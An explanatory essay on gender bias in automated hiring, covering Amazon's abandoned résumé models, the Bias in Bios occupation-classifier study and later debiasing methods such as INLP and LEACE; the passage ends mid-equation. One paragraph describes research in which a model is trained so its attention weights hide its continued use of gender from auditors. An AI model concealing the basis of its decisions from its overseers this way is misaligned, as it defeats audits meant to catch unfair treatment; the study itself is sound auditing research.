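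**(b) Unequal hiring rates.** The proportions of men and women are the same as in (a), but the employer hires 12% of the men and 6% of the women. There are ten times as many applicants, to keep the counts whole. The employer hires 18 of the 300 women with the word on their résumés and rejects 282, odds of 0.064. It hires 1,092 of the other 9,700 applicants and rejects 8,608, odds of 0.127. The odds ratio is about 0.50 and the weight about −0.69.

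**(c) Past résumés against a wider pool.** This employer wants to find people who have never applied, so it has no hiring decisions to learn from. It trains a model to distinguish the résumés it has received from those of a wider pool of workers, and gives high scores to people who resemble its past applicants. Women wrote 15% of the past résumés and 45% of those in the pool. In a sample of 1,000 from each, the word appears on 30 past résumés and 90 from the pool, so the odds that a résumé with the word came from a past applicant are 0.33. For the remaining 970 and 910 résumés, the odds are 1.07. The odds ratio is about 0.31 and the weight about −1.16.

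| Case | Women among positive examples | Women among negative examples | Odds ratio | Weight on "women's" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Equal hiring rates | 15% | 15% | 1.00 | 0 |
| (b) Unequal hiring rates | 8% | 16% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| (c) Past résumés against a wider pool | 15% | 45% | 0.31 | −1.16 |

The penalty appears only where women's share differs between the two columns. A résumé that would otherwise get a probability of 50% gets 33% with the weight from (b) and 24% with the weight from (c).

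If the employer in (b) had received equal numbers of applications from men and women but still hired men at twice the rate of women, the weight would be −0.48. The penalty would be smaller only because more of the résumés without the word would come from women.

A shortage of women's résumés does make the weights unreliable. In case (a) the model has only 30 examples of the word "women's". If each of those women has a 10% chance of being hired, there is a 4% chance that none of them is, and the model would then treat the word as a near-certain sign of rejection. This would happen in about 21 of 500 such models. In about 37 others, the employer would by chance hire at least six of the 30, double the expected number, and the model would raise the scores of résumés containing the word. Chance could therefore explain a penalty in some of Amazon's models, but probably not a consistent penalty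 across them.

### Which design Amazon used

Later writers have made incompatible assumptions about the design. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the word "women's" predicted rejection, which implies that the models learned from hiring decisions, as in (b). Goodman assumed that the software looked for résumés like those of Amazon's existing engineers, and *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) likewise names the company's own workforce as the training data. Both descriptions are closer to (c). Dastin wrote only that the models observed patterns in résumés submitted to the company, and did not say what label, if any, the team had attached to them.

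Two details in the Reuters article offer some evidence. The plan to crawl the web fits (c), because there are no hiring decisions to learn from for people who have never applied to Amazon. The low weight on common IT skills fits (b) better. Nearly every applicant for a programming job lists programming languages, so the languages do little to separate those the company hires from those it doesn't. They would have been among the strongest signals if the comparison had been with workers from every occupation.

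Neither detail is decisive. If the wider pool in (c) consisted only of IT workers, programming languages would again carry little weight. A common search-engine formula also gives little weight to common words, and it needs no labels. It multiplies each word's count by the natural logarithm of a ratio, the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. Each use of a word found on 90% of résumés counts for 0.1, and each use of a word found on 5% counts for 3.0.

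The answer would change what Amazon needed to fix. In (b) the penalty comes from the company's hiring decisions. Recruiters may have preferred men, or the women who applied may have had less experience on average, and the model cannot distinguish between these causes. In (c) the penalty comes from who applied in the past and from the developers' decision to treat resemblance to those applicants as merit, so it could arise even if every recruiter was fair. A penalty on "women's" therefore does not prove that Amazon's recruiters discriminated against women.

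### Why editing the terms was not enough

Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said the software could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. They did not say that it later did, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* asserts this. The preference for "executed" and "captured" might be an example, but Dastin doesn't say whether the team discovered it before or after the edits.

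The sources had good reason to worry. In case (c), suppose the weight on "women's" is set to zero, 10% of women and 1% of men mention softball on their résumés, and 30% of men and 15% of women use the verb "executed". "Softball" then appears on 2.35% of the past résumés and 5.05% of those in the pool, which gives it a weight of −0.79. By the same calculation, "executed" gets +0.24. A woman who mentions softball and writes "carried out" therefore scores about one point lower than an equally good man who writes "executed" and doesn't mention softball. Setting the weight on "women's" to zero removes a penalty of 1.16, but these two terms, neither of which names a gender, leave one almost as large.

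The effect of the edit also depends on how the engineers made it. If they set a word's weight to zero in a finished model, the other weights stay the same. If they delete the word from the data and retrain the model, words that often appear with it can pick up part of its weight, because the model is still fitted to the same labels. For instance, the name of a women's college would become a more useful predictor once "women's" was removed.

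The visible penalty on "women's" can also be a small part of a model's total penalty against women. In the invented cases, the word appears on only a fifth of women's résumés, so penalizing it doesn't affect the other four fifths. A model with 50,000 terms may be able to infer the gender of far more applicants. If it could do so perfectly in case (c), it would score every woman 1.53 points below an otherwise identical man, and deleting one word would barely change that gap.

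Developers cannot tell whether an edit has removed a model's bias by checking a list of words. They have to examine the model's results, for example by comparing the scores it gives equally qualified men and women. They can also train a second model to guess gender from the remaining terms. If it succeeds, the first model could be using the same information, though it may not be. "Bias in Bios", by De-Arteaga and colleagues, later measured bias in occupation classifiers after explicit gender indicators such as names and pronouns had been removed, and found that some bias remained.

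Deleting every word that correlates with gender is not a good solution either. Words such as "executed" may describe a person's actual responsibilities, and without them the model would have less evidence about both men and women.

### Amazon's later hiring tools

One of Dastin's sources said Amazon was still using a "much-watered down version" of the old system for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. Another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again to automate applicant screening, this time with a focus on diversity.

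A successor became public in 2022, when the news site Recode reported on a leaked internal paper from 2021. *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign* (2022), an article in the recruiting trade publication ERE, summarises the report. The system, called Automated Applicant Evaluation, predicted which applicants for certain corporate and warehouse jobs would succeed and sent them to an interview without a recruiter's involvement. To make these predictions, it reportedly looked for applications that resembled the résumés of high-performing employees. Amazon was offering buyouts to hundreds of recruiters at the time, but ERE warned against assuming that the software was the reason.

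This design resembles case (c), with high performers in place of past applicants. Whether it penalises women depends on how women's share of the high performers compares with their share of the applicants. If both are 30%, there is no statistical basis for penalising a word like "women's". If women make up 15% of the high performers and 30% of the applicants, such a basis exists, and the cause could be biased performance ratings or that Amazon had employed few women in that job.

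ERE quotes the internal paper's reassurance that the model achieved "precision comparable to that of the manual process" and was "not evidencing adverse impact." Precision is the share of selected people who turn out to be suitable. If the model selects 100 people and 80 are suitable, its precision is 80%, however many suitable women it has passed over. The claim about adverse impact addresses that risk more directly, but its meaning depends on which stage Amazon measured.

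Amazon described a process of this kind in an undated article on its website. For "some specific types of roles", machine learning identifies candidates who can advance without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés. Recruiters then review everyone else, so a low score is not a rejection. Suppose the software fast-tracks 20% of men and 10% of women, and recruiters pass a quarter of the remaining applicants of each gender. Overall, 40% of men and 32.5% of women advance, an impact ratio of 0.81, although the ratio for the software alone is 0.5. An employer who measured only the whole process could truthfully report that it met the four-fifths rule, whose threshold is 0.8.

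In the same article, Amazon said that it studies each tool before launch, monitors whether outcomes are comparable "across gender and race identities", and finds that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses the screening tool. It gave no selection rates or other figures by gender. Its assurances are more specific than those it gave about the earlier models, but outsiders still cannot check them.

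Amazon gave one figure in a later article, which looks ahead to "2026 and beyond". It said that software now assesses how well candidates fit a role during initial screening, and that those who reach an interview are 24% more likely to get a positive result in the first round than candidates screened without it. If 25 in 100 had succeeded before, 31 would succeed now. That would be a clear improvement on the almost random results of the Edinburgh models. But the figure covers only people who reached an interview, so it doesn't show how many suitable candidates the software missed or whether most of them were women. The article mentions testing for fairness but doesn't mention gender.

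In April 2026 Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, began offering other employers hiring software that interviews candidates by voice, gives them tests and scores the results (*Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)*, 2026). Bensinger reported for Reuters that candidates would know AI was screening them. The product is aimed at employers who hire in large numbers, as Amazon did when it hired about 250,000 seasonal workers in 2025.

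In TechTarget's *Amazon Connect Talent*, AWS vice president Pasquale DeMaio said Amazon had based the product on its internal AI hiring systems, and called the AI "less judgmental" than humans. Nothing connects the product technically with the 2014 models, which rated résumés for jobs that included software development. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs* list contact centres, retail, travel and logistics among the product's intended uses.

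AWS emphasises that the software assesses every candidate by the same criteria. This rules out some kinds of unfairness, such as a tired interviewer asking the last candidate harder questions, but the criteria themselves can be biased, as in a model that subtracts a point for every mention of "women's".

Amazon says that a recruiter makes the final decision, and that recruiters' dashboards show scores for competencies instead of résumés, with names and identifying information removed. Hiding this information may reduce bias among recruiters, but it cannot correct a score the AI has already assigned. The anonymity is also incomplete because, according to the FAQs, recruiters can play back recordings of the interviews, and a voice will often reveal a candidate's gender.

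## The Bias in Bios study of 2019

Outsiders have never been able to examine Amazon's recruiting models, but anyone can rebuild the classifiers in *Bias in Bios*, which no employer used. Microsoft published code that recreates the dataset in about four days on a machine with 64 processor cores. The study also reports how the classifiers' errors differed between men and women in each occupation, which Dastin's sources did not report for Amazon's models.

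### The dataset

To find a large number of people whose occupation and gender they could establish without asking them, De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for lines that begin with two capitalised words followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The titles came from the US government's standard list of occupations. The researchers kept the 28 most frequent, merged some variants (an economics professor counts as a professor) and removed duplicate biographies. Sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 yielded 397,340 biographies in English, with a median length of 72 words.

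The researchers took the occupation label from the first sentence of each biography and gave the classifier only the rest. In one invented example, the classifier has to predict "nurse" from the remaining text, which says that Nancy Lee graduated from Lehigh University and has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. The researchers determined gender from the pronouns. People usually write such biographies about themselves in the third person, so the researchers thought the pronouns would probably match how the subjects identify.

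The occupations range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Men make up 53.9% of the slightly smaller version of De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset that later researchers share.

These labels are more trustworthy than an employer's record of whom it hired, but each biography has only one. A professor of surgery is both a professor and a surgeon, but only the occupation named in the biography's first sentence counts as correct.

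### Three classifiers, each trained twice

The researchers trained their classifiers on 65% of the biographies, set aside 10% for adjustments and tested the classifiers on the remaining 25%, or 99,335 people. They compared three ways of turning a biography into numbers.

The simplest was a bag of words with a separate logistic regression for each occupation. Another replaced each word with its embedding, averaged the embeddings into one list of numbers and fitted logistic regressions to that. The most elaborate was a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order, once forwards and once backwards, and computes for each position t a list of numbers hₜ that depends on the surrounding words. The network then combines the positions:

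biography = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The αs are attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Positions with larger weights contribute more to the combined list, which the network's last layer uses to predict the occupation.

The researchers trained each classifier once on the full text and once on scrubbed text. Scrubbing deleted the person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". Words such as "husband" and "women" stayed in.

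### Larger gaps in more lopsided occupations

For every classifier, the TPR gender gap rose with women's share of the occupation, with or without scrubbing.

| | Bag of words | Word embeddings | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of gap with women's share, full text | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Same correlation, scrubbed text | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Predictions that change when gender indicators are swapped | 5.5% | 12.2% | 4.6% |
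| Accuracy in guessing gender from scrubbed text | 65.5% | not reported | 68.2% |

A squared correlation is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. Women's share of an occupation accounts for 67% to 74% of the variation in the gaps on the full text and 50% to 55% on the scrubbed text.

However, a correlation does not measure the size of the gaps, and it would have stayed the same if scrubbing had halved every gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues report separately that scrubbing made the gaps smaller, though some stayed very large, and hardly changed the classifiers' overall accuracy. The findings for this task contrast with earlier work, in which withholding sensitive attributes from a model had made its results less fair.

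Surgeons are the study's main example. The bag-of-words classifier with full text correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 points. The test data contained roughly 500 female surgeons, which puts the margin of error at about 5 points either way, so the random selection of test biographies cannot explain the gap. Gaps for the smallest occupations are much less certain. For example, the test data contained only about 350 rappers, men and women combined.

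Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, tested how stable such results are. They drew 50 random samples of the biographies at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000, and trained a small language model on each sample. In the largest samples, the gap for surgeons favoured men, as in the original study. In the smallest, where the model labelled only about 41 people in the test data as surgeons, some samples produced a gap in women's favour. A company that audits its software on a few thousand applicants could therefore find a gap in either direction by chance.

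In the same experiment, the models recognised women physicians more often than men physicians, so such classifiers do not miss women in all prestigious jobs. Women were 49.5% of the physicians. Their advantage grew when Jourdan and colleagues gave everyone the same first name and pronouns. It must therefore have come from something else in the biographies, and not from the models using pronouns to settle doubtful cases by labelling women "physician" and men "surgeon".

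### What changes when only the pronouns change

To isolate the effect of explicit gender indicators, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped male and female pronouns and titles, leaving the descriptions of people's work unchanged. When they ran the classifiers again, between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier.

The researchers then looked at biographies that the bag-of-words classifier got right only after the swap. Among women, it had mistaken rappers for models, pastors for teachers, software engineers for professors, and surgeons for professors or physicians. Among men, it had mistaken paralegals for attorneys and interior designers for architects. These errors moved people towards occupations where their own gender was more common.

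The percentages published with these pairs don't fit the study's definition of them. The study defines each one as a share of the people in an occupation whom the classifier recognised only after the swap, so the shares for all 27 possible wrong answers should add up to 100%. But the fifth-largest value for men is 3.3%, so for any occupation outside the top five, the 27 shares can add up to at most about 89%. The researchers probably divided by a larger group, such as all the men in the occupation.

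Explicit gender indicators account for only part of the gaps. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) fitted two newer language models to the same biographies and calculated two TPR gaps for each occupation, one between women's and men's biographies and one between versions of the same biographies with women's and men's indicators. The second gap was closer to zero for nearly every occupation, and for a few, such as pastors and DJs in one of the models, the two gaps had opposite signs. An audit that only swapped pronouns would have understated how differently these models treated women's and men's biographies.

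### How a classifier compounds an imbalance

Suppose a recruiter looks for surgeons and finds only those whom the classifier recognises. Let π be women's share of all surgeons. Bayes' rule gives women's share of the surgeons the recruiter finds:

P(woman | surgeon and recognised) = π × TPR(women) / [π × TPR(women) + (1 − π) × TPR(men)]

The top of the fraction is the proportion of all surgeons who are women and whom the classifier recognises. The bottom adds the men it recognises. Dividing the women's part by the men's part gives the ratio of women to men among the correct predictions:

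women / men among the recognised = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR(women) / TPR(men)]

The first factor is the ratio of women to men in the occupation. If the classifier correctly classifies women in the occupation less often than men, the second factor is below 1, so women's share of the correct predictions must be smaller than their share of the occupation. The theorem in the study also assumes that women are fewer than half of the occupation. The inequality holds without this condition, but the condition makes the result a compounding imbalance, in which the smaller group's share shrinks further.

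Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. In a group of 10,000 surgeons with the same proportions, 1,460 would be women and 8,540 would be men. The classifier would correctly identify 54.5% of the women (796) and 71% of the men (6,063), so women would make up 11.6% of the 6,859 surgeons it correctly identified.

The calculation covers only correct predictions, but the recruiter's list would also include people whom the classifier wrongly labelled surgeons. If these included enough women physicians, women's share of the list could match their share of the profession, even though the list left out nearly half the women who are surgeons.

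De-Arteaga and colleagues connected the theorem to the philosopher Deborah Hellman's argument that people have a moral duty not to harm others through actions that draw on an earlier injustice and make it worse. A classifier trained on data from a profession that had kept women out could do this even if its developers meant no harm. The argument applies only where past discrimination produced the imbalance, and the theorem cannot be used to determine whether it did so in a given occupation.

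### The ten-step simulation

The researchers then simulated what would happen if people met such a classifier again and again. They fitted a straight line to the recurrent network's results, which gives an expected gap for any share of women:

gap = β₀ + β₁ × π

In each round, the computer looked up the gap for the current share, calculated women's share of the correct predictions with the formula above, and used that as the share for the next round. (The published equation adds the gap where the study's definition requires subtracting it, presumably a misprint.) Many pairs of true positive rates have the same gap, such as 60% and 80% or 70% and 90%, so the researchers plotted a band of results instead of a single line. The imbalances grew over ten rounds.

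If the true positive rates for surgeons stayed at 54.5% for women and 71% for men, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 11.6% after one round, 9.2% after two and 1.2% after ten. In the simulation, the gap between the rates also widens as women's share shrinks, which makes the decline steeper.

This result depends on the assumption that each round's correct predictions form the whole of the next pool. In effect, a surgeon whom the classifier misses leaves the profession, and nobody joins it by another route. In reality, surgeons whom a recruiter overlooks usually keep their jobs, and medical schools train new surgeons. If the classifier instead determined a tenth of each new pool, and the other nine tenths had the same share of women as the previous pool, women would be 11.8% of surgeons after ten rounds instead of 1.2%.

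The simulation also assumes that the straight line, which comes from comparing different occupations at one time, can predict how the gap within a single occupation would change as women left. Nobody has observed such a change. The simulation is best read as an illustration of a feedback loop that could arise if employers relied heavily on such software, not as a forecast for any profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the familiar term "leaky pipeline" for this loop.

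### The proxies that scrubbing leaves behind

If men and women in the same occupation wrote identical biographies apart from names and pronouns, scrubbing would make their true positive rates equal and their gender impossible to guess. The researchers tested the second prediction by training new models to predict gender from scrubbed biographies. They used 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 biographies of each gender in the training data, so the models could not predict gender from occupation alone. The bag-of-words model was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance.

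To find out which words revealed gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues added up the attention that the gender-predicting network gave to each word. Across several runs, the top words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". They then compared the occupation classifier's attention to these words with and without scrubbing. After training on scrubbed text, the classifier gave "women" more attention in every occupation. Attention to "husband" and "wife" also increased, but by less. They concluded that the classifier was using these words as proxies for the pronouns that scrubbing had removed.

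"Bias in Bios" also tested the network trained on scrubbed biographies with unscrubbed ones. The network put a great deal of attention on "she", a word absent from its training data. In the embeddings, the vector for "she" lies close to those for "woman" and "mother", so whatever the network had learned about those words carried over. An employer who scrubs the training data but not the incoming applications could end up with a system that responds to pronouns more strongly than before.

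Amazon's models marked down résumés with the word "women's", according to Dastin's sources, and the nearly identical "women" heads the list of proxies in Bias in Bios. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an attention weight is never negative, so it shows that a word matters but not whether it makes a given occupation more or less likely. In a classifier that must choose among 28 occupations, "women" can make "nurse" more likely and "surgeon" less likely, whereas a system that only rates candidates as better or worse lowers the score for any word it associates with weak candidates. A proxy also need not do damage, since the network paid attention to "women" even in occupations where the TPR gap was close to zero.

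Attention weights are also weaker evidence than the study suggests. Some of the increase after scrubbing occurs simply because the weights sum to one. If pronouns and names had received 10% of the attention in a biography, deleting them would raise the average weight of the other words by a ninth, even if the network treated those words as before. And the weights apply to the numbers hₜ, which already contain information from neighbouring words.

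Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, used the surgeons and physicians from this dataset to show how unreliable attention weights can be. They discarded 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that gender strongly predicted occupation. Their simplest model put 51.4% of its attention on gender words and was right 96.3% of the time. Penalizing that attention during training cut it to 1.3%, but accuracy was still 96.2%, compared with 93.8% for a model without access to the gender words. The penalized model was still using gender despite its low attention to gender words. The *Bias in Bios* network was not trained to hide its use of gender, but the experiment shows that an auditor cannot conclude from low attention to gender words that a system ignores gender.

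Chen and colleagues provided better evidence for proxies by training a bag-of-words classifier, which has easily interpreted weights, on the biographies. They set its weights for all explicit gender indicators to zero. Swapping pronouns then had no effect, but true positive rates still differed between actual women and men in most occupations.

### From biographies to job applications

People write biographies to present themselves to the public, whereas they write applications for a particular employer. The dataset is also limited to people with a web page that introduces them in one standard way. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the subjects differ from the workforce as a whole and that someone else may have written some of the texts, but they argue that the make-up of the sample is unlikely to undermine their findings. That is a fair defence of the claim that scrubbing can leave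 gaps behind, because one large example is enough to show it. It does not justify applying the 16.5-point figure to an employer's own applicants.

Evidence from real résumés supports the study's finding that proxies for gender remain after explicit indicators are removed, even when men and women have comparable careers. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, obtained 709,000 résumés from eight US technology firms and paired men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills. They removed names, contact details, hobbies and gendered words such as "waitress", then trained models to predict gender. Given one résumé by a woman and one by a man, a method based on word counts identified the woman's 75% of the time and a neural network did so 82% of the time. The most predictive words included "ballet", "receptionist" and "Wellesley" (a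 women's college) for women, and "scout", "forklift" and "sergeant" for men. The test did not measure whether a screening system would use this information against women.

Another objection is that recognising a surgeon is not the same as judging whether they are a good one. The researchers reply that recruiting software has to establish people's occupations, skills and interests before it can recommend anyone, and that occupation is the simplest of these. Still, the study has no data on the quality of anyone's work, so it cannot show whether a system that ranks applicants would underrate women.

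The dataset also has only two genders. De-Arteaga and colleagues wrote that this simplification "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". Two of them later worked on an attempt to fill the gap, which Cheng and Mackey describe in *Social Norm Bias* (2021). The researchers searched for biographies with pronouns such as "they" and "xe", and read 2,000 of the texts by hand because "they" usually refers to several people. Professor was the only occupation with more than 20 usable biographies, and with 21 of them the results were too uncertain to interpret.

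### Why the cause of the gap is ambiguous

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps that remain after scrubbing. Men and women may describe the same work differently, or they may do different work within the same occupation.

The share of women varies widely between medical specialties. Women were 22% of general surgeons but 5.8% of orthopaedic surgeons, according to *Nation's physician workforce evolves*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). By 2025 their share was 7.0% in orthopaedics and 65.1% in obstetrics and gynaecology, according to the AAMC's *2025 key findings*. A classifier trained mostly on men's biographies will learn the vocabulary of the fields in which men work.

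An invented example shows how this alone can produce a gap. Suppose surgeons work in one of two fields. The classifier recognises 80% of those in the more common field and 40% of those in the less common one, and within each field the rate is the same for men and women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the common field (80% recognised) | 85% | 40% |
| Share in the less common field (40% recognised) | 15% | 60% |
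| True positive rate overall | 74% | 56% |

The TPR gap is minus 18 points, close to the one in the study, even though the classifier is equally likely to recognize a woman and a man in the same field. The gap could be just as large if men and women were spread evenly over the fields but the classifier scored biographies lower when they mentioned a husband or a women's association. Comparing men and women within each field would distinguish the two explanations, but the dataset can't be used for this because it records that someone is a surgeon but not what kind.

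Cheng and Mackey provide indirect evidence. They built a score for how closely a biography resembles those of women in general, then compared women within each occupation. In occupations dominated by men, the classifiers tended to give women with more "feminine" biographies a lower probability of having their actual occupation. The higher the share of men in an occupation, the stronger this tendency was, with a correlation of 0.80 for the bag-of-words classifier and 0.85 for the one using word embeddings. They then recalculated the score without words typical of the occupation, such as "computer" for software engineers. The correlations fell to 0.52 and 0.60 but did not disappear, which suggests that wording unrelated to the job contributes to the tendency. For BERT, a language model from 2018, the correlation fell from 0.46 to about zero.

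Specialisation could explain even the positive results. A woman whose biography contains more typically feminine wording may also be more likely to work in a field with few men, and that field's vocabulary, rather than the feminine wording, may lower her predicted probability.

The cause matters for the remedy, though it makes no difference to a surgeon whom recruiters fail to find, and the compounding theorem holds either way. If specialisation is responsible, the classifier needs more examples from the fields it handles badly, and deleting words that reveal gender could make matters worse by removing the names of those fields. If irrelevant wording is responsible, developers should stop the classifier from using it. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) leaned towards the irrelevant-wording explanation in *What's in a Name?*, which contained the earliest remedy proposed for this dataset.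 They argued that coding experience should raise the probability of "software engineer", but that there is no good reason for a mention of softball to lower it.

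## Attempts to remove gender from occupation classifiers, 2019 to 2026

Removing names and pronouns from the biographies in Bias in Bios left large gaps in classifier accuracy between men and women, so researchers began to change the classifiers as well as the text. Some penalised predictions linked to gender during training, others removed gender information from the numbers that represent each biography, and later groups disabled parts of trained models. Most of these methods reduce accuracy only slightly, but they tend to leave large gaps between men and women in individual occupations.

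### Penalising a link with names

Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues wanted a remedy for developers who have no record of people's gender or may not legally use one. They used names instead. In a word embedding, typical women's names lie close together, as do typical men's names, so the vector for a name carries information about gender (and about race). The researchers added a penalty to the error that training minimises:

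total loss = classification error + λ × size of the covariance between p and n

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to a person's true occupation, n is the vector for the person's name, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the mean, across people, of the product of each person's deviations from the two averages.

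Suppose a name's vector is a single number, +1 for two women surgeons and −1 for two men. The classifier gives "surgeon" probabilities of 50% and 60% for the women and 80% and 90% for the men. The average is 70%, so the deviations from it are −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2. Multiplying each deviation by the number for that surgeon's name gives −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, with a mean of −0.15. The penalty is therefore 0.15λ, and it would be zero if all four surgeons got 70%. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the women's probabilities or by lowering the men's.

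The classifier needs names only during training. A variant sorted the names into clusters and penalised differences between the clusters' average probabilities. Romanov and colleagues reported that both versions reduced gender and race gaps with almost no loss in the overall true positive rate.

To compare classifiers, they condensed the TPR gender gaps for all K occupations into a root mean square (RMS):

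RMS gap = √[(gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gap_K²) / K]

Squaring keeps gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. If the gaps in four occupations are +40, +20, −6 and −30 points, their average is only +6, which looks like a slight advantage for women. The RMS gap is 27, because the classifier misses many men in two occupations and many women in another. The RMS gives every occupation the same weight, so a chance result among a few hundred rappers counts as much as a reliable one among tens of thousands of professors.

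### Projecting gender out of the vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues had subtracted a gender direction from the vectors of single words. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to vectors that represent whole texts, such as the 768 numbers BERT computes for a biography. They called their method iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

It starts by fitting a linear predictor of gender, whose weights form a vector w. This is the direction along which the predictor tells women from men. The next step removes that direction from every biography's vector x:

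x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

If w = (0.6, 0.8), then w · w = 1. A woman's biography with the vector x = (2, 1) has w · x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the formula subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). A man's biography with the vector x = (0.2, −1.4) has w · x = −1, so the formula adds (0.6, 0.8) and also gives (0.8, −0.6). The two vectors are now identical, so no program could use them to tell the woman from the man, or to tell their occupations apart if one was a nurse and the other a surgeon.

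One projection is rarely enough, because a biography can reveal gender in several ways. Once the direction that reflects mentions of a husband is gone, a new predictor may find another that reflects mentions of women's associations. INLP therefore fits another predictor to the cleaned vectors, removes its direction and repeats until the predictor does no better than guessing. A second round would reduce the two-number vectors above to zero. INLP can remove dozens of directions from BERT's vectors, but removing each one may also remove some information about occupations.

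Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the repeated rounds with a single calculation in *LEACE*. They proved that linear predictors can get no information about gender from a set of vectors if and only if the average vectors for women and men are equal. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the vectors so that their entries are uncorrelated and vary equally, removes the single direction that separates the two averages, and then undoes the rescaling.

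After LEACE edits the vectors, a logistic regression that tries to predict gender can do no better than giving everyone the same probability. This guarantee is exact for the data used in the calculation and approximate for new biographies, but it does not extend to non-linear predictors. Suppose two women have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and two men have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and a logistic regression gives everyone 50%. Yet multiplying the two numbers in each vector gives 1 for each woman and −1 for each man. A network with several layers can learn such a rule, so a developer who trains one on the cleaned vectors loses the guarantee.

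Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, compared these methods on BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios:

| Method | Accuracy | RMS gap | Largest gap in any occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| INLP | 80.7% | 14.9 | 45.5 |
| LEACE | 80.7% | 14.5 | 45.2 |
| Kernelised erasure | 79.8% | 16.5 | 49.3 |
| KINDER | 81.9% | 15.2 | 41.5 |

LEACE lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and reduced the RMS gap by about a tenth. Mogharabin and colleagues chose each method's settings for performance on the task, which favours light edits. More rounds of INLP might have reduced the gap further, with a greater loss of accuracy.

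The last two methods also target non-linear traces of gender. KINDER computes a large set of non-linear features from each vector and removes the directions in which the averages for men and women differ. It achieved the highest accuracy and the smallest worst-case gap, but its RMS gap was larger than LEACE's. The gain in accuracy might come more from the extra features than from removing gender. Kernelised erasure, an earlier method, slightly widened both gaps. Surviving non-linear traces are therefore unlikely to be the only reason gaps remain.

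### Why erasing gender does not equalise true positive rates

Another reason is that LEACE equalises the average representations of all women and all men, whereas the TPR gap compares women and men in the same occupation.

In a hypothetical dataset of nurses and surgeons, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A "nurse" score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, with no difference between men and women in the same occupation. Its overall average is still 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so it predicts gender well, and LEACE will alter it to make those two averages equal. The altered score then either no longer distinguishes nurses from surgeons on average, or differs between men and women in at least one of the occupations. With 28 occupations there is more room to satisfy both aims, but they still conflict.

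*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains one network to predict the label (here, the occupation) and another to predict gender, and penalises statistical dependence between the two networks' internal vectors. The gender network can learn from a different dataset, so the method, like that of Romanov and colleagues, doesn't need gender labels for the texts being classified. Leteno and colleagues proved that dependence between predictions and gender is proportional to a weighted sum of departures from demographic parity (equal selection rates). To get equal true positive rates instead, developers have to measure the dependence separately within each occupation.

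### Does the bias come from the pretrained model or the biographies?

Developers usually build a text classifier in two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict words in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on labelled examples, such as biographies labelled with occupations. Researchers call bias in the pretrained model "upstream" and bias in the finished classifier "downstream". If upstream bias caused downstream bias, removing it from one pretrained model would help every classifier built on that model.

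In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether reducing bias in a pretrained model also reduces bias in classifiers built from it. They altered pretrained models to reduce stereotyped associations, then fine-tuned them on Bias in Bios and on a dataset of toxic comments. The alterations did little to reduce the classifiers' bias, which was more closely related to the fine-tuning data. For pretrained models, simple changes to how often groups appeared with labels in that data did not help either.

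*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, by Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), mostly confirms these results. The three researchers, who work at the bank Wells Fargo, fine-tuned three versions of BERT on biographies without pronouns: the normal pretrained model, one with random noise added to its word embeddings, and one with random weights instead of pretraining. The pattern of bias across occupations after fine-tuning was much the same in all three. Since the model with no pretraining developed similar gaps, the biographies must be enough to produce them.

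The researchers then fitted a regression to the results for all versions and occupations:

log(women's TPR / men's TPR) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × women's share of the occupation

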